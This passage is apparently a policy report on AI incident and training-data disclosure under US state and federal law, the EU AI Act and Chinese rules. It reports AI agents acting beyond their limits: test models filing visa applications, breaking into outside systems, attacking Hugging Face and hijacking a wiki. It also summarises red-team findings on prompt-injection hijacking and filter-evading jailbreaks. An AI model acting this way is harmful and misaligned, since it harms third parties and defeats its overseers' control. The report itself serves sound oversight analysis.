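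*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic notified the State Department on October 8. That was at least a week after the company's discovery and more than four months after the first application. Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A rule requiring immediate reporting would have shortened the delay by some days in October, but it would not have prevented the delay over the summer unless it also made the company check its test records sooner.

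The State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic later switched off some of its test models' access to the live web and added more oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded for the administration. (Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The task force accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that this process was "not optional".

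The demand appears to have little legal force of its own. A president can instruct federal agencies, but private companies can be bound only by a statute, a regulation made under one, or a contract. The task force cited no statute or regulation. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, which is probably the September accord, but that accord was voluntary and its reported terms did not include telling the government about incidents. The June order did not require any reporting either, and the statement named no penalty.

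The task force had also not yet built a system for receiving reports. It held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, was to create a channel for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules. If the task force keeps to its schedule, it will finish in mid-February 2027.

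A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The government buys AI models and can put reporting duties into its contracts. It could also make reporting compulsory by other means. According to WSGR Data Advisor's analysis, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supplies, to require information from developers. Since June, developers have also known how quickly the Commerce Department can restrict a model. The duty to report is backed by what officials might do under other powers, so it is hard for a company to know what it must report, how soon, or what it risks by getting this wrong.

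The White House's treatment of Anthropic may also discourage future reports. The company found and reported the problem, and within about a day officials had publicly described its conduct as fraudulent. The June order had already directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It is unclear whether a developer commits that crime when its model acts against instructions, since the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, but company lawyers will want to consider the question before anyone calls the government. Officials may reply that they can't excuse serious lapses just because companies admit them. Both concerns are reasonable, and a reporting rule could address them by treating prompt reports more leniently than late ones. Officials threatened action over "delayed notification" in their statement but didn't offer any leniency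 for early reports.

### Flaws that government testers found

The best evidence for voluntary sharing comes from cases where government testers found a problem and the developer fixed it. Two companies published such cases in September 2025.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI described a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown software flaws, which looked harmless at first because OpenAI's other defenses blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

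UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of models without safeguards, and internal guidance on what the safeguards should block. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its filters and enforcement in response to some of them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives similar examples. Testers fooled an early version of Anthropic's filters by adding notes claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests, by disguising the text with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method, because the weakness was more general.

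These substantial results depended on access that ordinary customers don't have. Testers who can see how a filter is built, and try the model with and without it, know which part to attack. The companies probably gave the testers so much access because they trusted them to help. Officials with a subpoena might have received the documents it listed, but they would have been less likely to get months of answers from engineers.

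However, the companies chose which cases to publish, and they had little reason to publish the ones that ended badly. We don't know how often testers reported a flaw that a developer declined to fix. The published cases are also ones where the company's interests matched the public's. A flaw in ChatGPT Agent threatened OpenAI's customers, and fixing it took a day. If testers had found that a whole model was too dangerous to release, the fix would have taken months of work, and the developer might have lost its lead over competitors. There seems to be no public case of a developer canceling a release because of tests under a voluntary agreement. The closest is OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, but the White House asked for that restriction.

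Voluntary sharing has given two governments early access to many of the most capable models and has made some products safer. But developers still decide whether to give testers a particular model, how long the testers keep it, and whether to wait for their results. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI could only acknowledge that it hadn't tested the model.

Developers also decide how hard to look for incidents that nobody else has seen. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator, came across a batch of records that Anthropic had missed and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reported that this break-in had happened in January.

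## What can American law make developers disclose?

For about a year, American developers had a legal duty to tell the federal government what they were training. That duty came from an executive order President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health.

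Until officials wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

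Developers had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the weights and how they guarded them, and report the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. At first, those results had to cover the model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself, among other things. The order did not require developers to share the weights or the contents of the training data.

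The disclosure duty began before a model existed, so officials could learn of a model months before its release, or of one the company never meant to release.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty rested on an executive order, so he could end it without Congress. The government does not seem to have published any of the reports, so it is hard to say how complete they were or whether officials acted on any of them.

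### Three state laws

State legislatures have since filled part of the gap. The final texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), better known as the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They share much of their wording, including the 10²⁶ threshold from the 2023 order. All three also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

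| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
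| What the state gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of the company's owners and contacts | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
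| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Confidentiality | Public-records requests cannot reach incident reports or internal-use summaries | Same | Same, and the exemption also covers unredacted audit reports |

None of these laws gives officials access to a model's weights or training data, or the right to test a model. Officials receive only text that the developer or its auditor has written.

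Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models operate nationwide. That standard may not last. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. All three states have partly planned for this, and would let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead if it were at least as strict.

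A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted originals for five years, but officials have no routine right to read them. An attorney general who suspected a violation could try to get them by subpoena.

Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring audits. Neither of the other two states requires them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had considered audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped them, along with protections for whistleblowers. The Illinois auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions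 of anything the developer has published. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither is allowed to have a financial stake in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The state gets the report only after the developer has redacted it, so the attorney general will know less than the auditor.

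### Which incidents count

The 72-hour deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of these laws. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but officials would probably already know about it before the developer reported it.

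The remaining clause does not require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. Because OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, this is probably the only clause that could apply to the attack, and lawyers could dispute every part of it. Anthropic's 20 visa applications almost certainly fall outside it. Even if all three laws had been in force, developers might not have had to report either of the two AI incidents that most alarmed officials in 2026.

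Smaller developers have to report incidents too, but the penalty clauses cover only those with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company just above that line, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The bigger deterrent is probably how bad a hidden incident would look in a later lawsuit.

Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must produce anonymized summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Until the first summary, outsiders have no official count of the reports made under the law.

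### Models that never leave the company

Developers have to publish a report on a model when they deploy it, that is, when they make it available to someone outside the company. Giving outside testers access doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can give CAISI early access without publishing anything first. A model that only staff use, to write code or help build its successor, could run for a year without triggering a report.

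For these models, the state relies on the quarterly summaries. A large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws don't require the summary to name the models, say when each went into service or describe what they can do. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Its published framework must still explain how it handles these risks, and it can be fined for ignoring that framework. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

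An authority cannot ask about a system it does not know exists. If a company reports to California that its internal use of models poses little risk, officials can't tell whether the assessment covered its newest model or only the one before it. They could ask, but would have to accept the answer because they have no list of models to check it against. Employees might report what the company leaves out. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, but someone must still be willing to come forward.

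The 2023 order avoided this problem because it covered planned training runs. New York and Illinois may be able to do something similar without new legislation. From January, large developers need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in either state, and the statement must contain "all the information required" by the responsible office. New York's office can also adopt rules that add reporting requirements. Either state could try asking developers to list the models above the threshold that their staff already use, with the date each entered service. Such a list would reveal little that a competitor could use. The rule would need to define what counts as a separate model, since a developer may train many experimental versions. A company might also argue in court that a statement about owners and addresses was never meant to include its research.

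### California's training-data law

SB 53 and its counterparts barely touch training data. Another California law, AB 2013, deals with nothing else. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, even a free one, has had to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022 and has no minimum company size. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) sets out its twelve topics:

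- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
- the types of data
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
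- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An author can't learn from it whether OpenAI used a particular novel, and a rival would learn little from it.

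xAI, the developer of Grok, also published a summary in broad categories, but it sued as well. It filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. As Goodwin summarizes the complaint, xAI looks for good data that its competitors aren't using and spends heavily to keep its choices secret. It argues that publishing the types and quantities of data, or any source more specific than the internet as a whole, would destroy the value of those secrets. It also claims that the law is too vague to follow and forces the company to speak.

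On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he let xAI sue because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company, but found its property claim too abstract. xAI appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The panel is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has made a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.

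### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, under federal law, the government had to keep such data secret, so Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy, and the government might owe it money for breaking that commitment. Monsanto had no good claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such commitment, or after 1978, when a new statute specified how the agency could use and disclose what companies sent. A government that promises secrecy can therefore face a property claim if it later breaks the promise.

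A rule that wipes out all the economic value of property is a taking. If the rule only reduces the value, courts apply the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case. They weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested, and the "character" of what the government did. Musser calls the meaning of that last factor "often mysterious".

If a state ordered developers to publish the exact shares of code, mathematics and web text in their training data, a developer with an unusually good mixture might lose a lot of value because its rivals could copy it. The developer's expectation of secrecy would be stronger for a model trained before the law passed than for one trained afterwards, when it knew that doing business in the state required disclosure. The state could defend its conduct better with evidence that publication made people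 safer than with a general appeal to transparency.

According to Musser, a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. The two judges who voted to strike it down disagreed about why, so the case gives later courts no agreed rule. One thought publication was a total wipeout, since a published secret is no longer a secret. The other would have kept the wipeout rule for land, but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway.

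xAI makes both arguments against AB 2013. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no company that has won a trade-secret case on the wipeout argument, although one judge in *Philip Morris* accepted a version of it. Both arguments also need an actual secret that the law would expose. A company with a clever method for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how, and OpenAI's summary suggests that California will accept something very general.

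xAI has a better argument about its older models. California can tell a company that disclosure is a condition of selling there, and a company that dislikes the condition can stay away. But xAI can't go back and decide not to release a model in 2024. Hattingh replies that nobody had good reason to expect permanent secrecy in such a new industry, particularly in a state that already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. That seems right for a broad summary. It would be less convincing if the state later demanded the full recipe for the same old models.

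SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safer from this kind of challenge, Hattingh argues, because they concern threats to many lives and let developers keep trade secrets out of what they publish. But this exemption may keep the public from seeing the details that would let it judge whether a safety claim is true.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The difficulty of defending a disclosure law depends largely on how a court classifies the speech. Courts are most lenient when a law requires plain factual information about a product the company sells, such as a nutrition label. They usually apply a middle level of scrutiny to other commercial speech. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which xAI wants and which would require California to show that its law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest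 closely.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied the middle level of scrutiny. On appeal, Attorney General Bonta called them "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between products, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI replied that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued in a brief that large technology companies control what the public can learn about these systems and that disclosure laws can loosen that control. The institute describes the brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

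California lost a similar case in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Those reports would have forced companies to state positions on contested questions. AB 2013 should be easier to defend because the number of documents in a dataset is a fact. But at the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the state's lawyers on the limits of its power to demand information.

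A recent ruling on California's climate laws may indicate how courts will treat AI disclosure rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges come to distinguish what a company can measure from what it must predict, requiring developers to disclose the size of a dataset would be permissible, but SB 53's requirement that they publish summaries of their risk assessments might not be.

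### Reporting to an agency in confidence

A state that wants sensitive details can more easily defend a law that requires developers to report them confidentially to an agency. A trade secret survives a confidential filing, so the argument that disclosure destroys its entire value fails. The developer's loss would also be small under the *Penn Central* test for takings. Free-speech objections are weaker too, because companies routinely file private reports with governments, on subjects from taxes to workplace injuries, and nobody mistakes these filings for the company's public message.

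The agency does have to keep the secret. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state had promised not to publish them. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, which an AI developer could not easily invoke for its training data, but it shows that a promise of confidentiality does not automatically make a reporting rule constitutional and that judges will look at how well the state has kept past promises.

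Two laws matter most for information a developer gives to a federal body such as CAISI. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, has an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption covers information a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job.

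These protections are limited. A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its records. The act allows any disclosure that another law authorizes, so the Court in *Monsanto* did not treat it as a guarantee of secrecy. It also applies only to federal employees, so state officials who receive reports under SB 53 follow state rules. Those rules require California's emergency services office to limit reports about the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know.

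This kind of confidentiality also does not stop officials from using the information themselves. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government after "strongly" considering the risk to trade secrets. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can then sue, and Illinois developers must send theirs to the attorney general directly. None of the three laws bars a state from citing a developer's own report in a case against it. The laws therefore give companies substantial protection from competitors but very little from prosecutors.

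If an agency collects detailed training data under a firm promise of confidentiality and later finds a danger that other developers and the public need to know about, it might also have to pay the developer for publishing the details under *Monsanto*. Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising permanent secrecy and say from the start when the agency may publish the data. Some scholars think that is enough to defeat a claim for compensation, while others argue that a state can't make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a license.

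He also recommends a procedure for compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court approved a system in which an arbitrator first decided what a company's data was worth. Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies no way to claim payment, and a court struck down its whole statute. With arbitration in place, a developer that won its case would more likely receive compensation than an order blocking the law, and the agency could keep collecting reports while the two sides argued about the amount.

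## What do the European Union and China require, and what do they receive?

The EU AI Act lets officials test a model, which none of the American state laws does. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. European law also protects trade secrets less than the American law on takings does. Open Future points out that the EU's trade-secrets directive expressly allows lawmakers to make companies reveal secrets in the public interest.

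### What a developer must publish, keep and hand over

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data, using a form drawn up by the European Commission. According to PYMNTS, the developer gives the types and amounts of data, names the public datasets it used, and lists the 10 percent of scraped web domains from which it took the most data.

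The reported amounts can be very rough. For text, the form offers three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two datasets could differ in size by a factor of nearly 10,000 and get the same entry. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that such broad ranges dilute the summary. The ranges also protect the quantities a competitor would most like to know.

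The AI Office checks whether the developer has filled in the form correctly, not whether a particular book was in the data. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, an author who sues must still prove that their book was in the data, and the summaries may expose developers to legal claims in other countries. For example, an American author could cite a European form in an American court.

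Officials can get much more than the public. The developer must maintain technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the act, it must include the model's architecture and size, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Developers don't have to file this documentation routinely, so it may go unread unless the AI Office asks for it.

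The act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Companies plan their computing budgets before training, so the Commission could learn of a model before it exists, as the American government could under the 2023 order.

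To learn more, the AI Office can start with Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if those answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Source code contains the instructions for training and running a model but not its weights, so a developer asked for them would probably argue that the law doesn't require it to hand them over.

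Draft rules for these evaluations, published in 2026, would have let the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging that could track the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed this because a developer that can watch the tests could adapt its model to them. Turning off the logs would also keep sensitive test questions from the developer.

After an evaluation, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or refusing access. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law.

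Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to The Next Web, the unit that polices the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect. With so few staff, its choice of what to investigate matters. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), urged the Commission not to focus only on hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights.

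### Who signed the code of practice

The act requires developers to manage systemic risks but leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways.

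Signatories to the safety chapter promise to give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk at about the time they release it. The report includes their risk assessment and test results. This is probably the most useful information the EU receives without asking, and the public sees at most a summary.

The list of the code's signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Google signed despite warning that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach, which is consistent with its lawsuit against California's training-data law. No major Chinese developer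 was on the list.

Meta and xAI still have to obey the act itself. A company that doesn't sign gives up a ready-made way to show that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

### The summaries so far

Leading developers were slow to publish their training-data summaries. Before enforcement began, Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although the law already required them for new models. By August 7, 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, all three had published at least one. The threat of a fine seems the most likely reason they did.

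AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the fullest count. The Dublin research group found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more were missing. Of the 38 it graded, most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The grading scale is AIAL's own, but some omissions are clear. No developer named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl without saying which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained.

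AIAL also had trouble finding the summaries, and sometimes came across one by accident on a page separate from the model's other documents. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not have needed a second one if Sol is a version of Luna, but an outsider can't tell whether it is.

The AI Office seems to be following up. In late August it wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the form or had ignored its informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

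### Waiting for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered the agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The US order that month barring foreigners from using Mythos 5 temporarily blocked that access.

On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Anthropic's Mythos model and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI, which has no legal power to demand anything, had published a finding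 about Mythos 5 on August 4, more than five weeks before the Commission's announcement.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June that access to models would become mandatory from August "where necessary". But when ENISA got Mythos 5, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". There is no sign that anyone invoked Article 92.

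Article 92 might have been a poor fit anyway, because it lets the AI Office check whether a developer complies with the act or investigate a systemic risk, whereas ENISA's job is to help defend Europe's networks. Anthropic had also given Mythos 5 to very few organizations, so it could have argued that the model was not on the European market. The Commission could have replied that Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to everyone, was built on the same weights.

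### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

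Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. She would not say which companies received requests. Not every developer got one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

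On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known recipients of such demands, after attacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. The cases were an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

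Nobody has published the voluntary documents, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies withheld information or hadn't anticipated the questions. Either way, the AI Office, unlike UK AISI, could take further action when it was dissatisfied.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Some of the questions came from a panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

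The request for every breach is the most important of these. California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of publicly disclosing only some of its incidents. The EU can now ask for all of them and impose a fine for incomplete answers, but the AI Office still has to detect that an answer is incomplete. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three research and advocacy groups, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has announced no findings against either company.

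### Does the act cover an escape during testing?

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably did not have to be reported, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model and the reporting duty applies to models on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

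A Commission official read the act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This happened in the Hugging Face attack, which also affected the company's European customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This makes sense as policy, but the act's text offers little support for it. The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on whether the test goes wrong. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines that as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack anyone.

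The Commission has a better argument in this case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI would presumably reply that the unreleased model was mainly responsible. The Commission would have lost its best argument if only unreleased models had taken part. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

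The act also hints that development matters. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The code of practice applies its commitment on incidents to a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the code is voluntary, so it can't extend the law to a company that objects.

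The Commission may find it easier to ask about an incident than to punish one. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and must keep them secure and manage their risks. How they contain their newest models is relevant to whether they do this competently, so a request under Article 91 could be lawful even if the incident were exempt. A company that disagreed could refuse and go to the EU's courts, but neither is known to have done so.

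Even where the duty applies, the threshold for a "serious incident" is unclear. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and alleged that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

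A third case involved a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. The company may have filed late. The code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable harm. Regulators would want to hear about such cases because they may be the only warning before a harmful one.

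### China's filing system

In China, a company generally has to satisfy officials before it launches a public chatbot. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses only internally.

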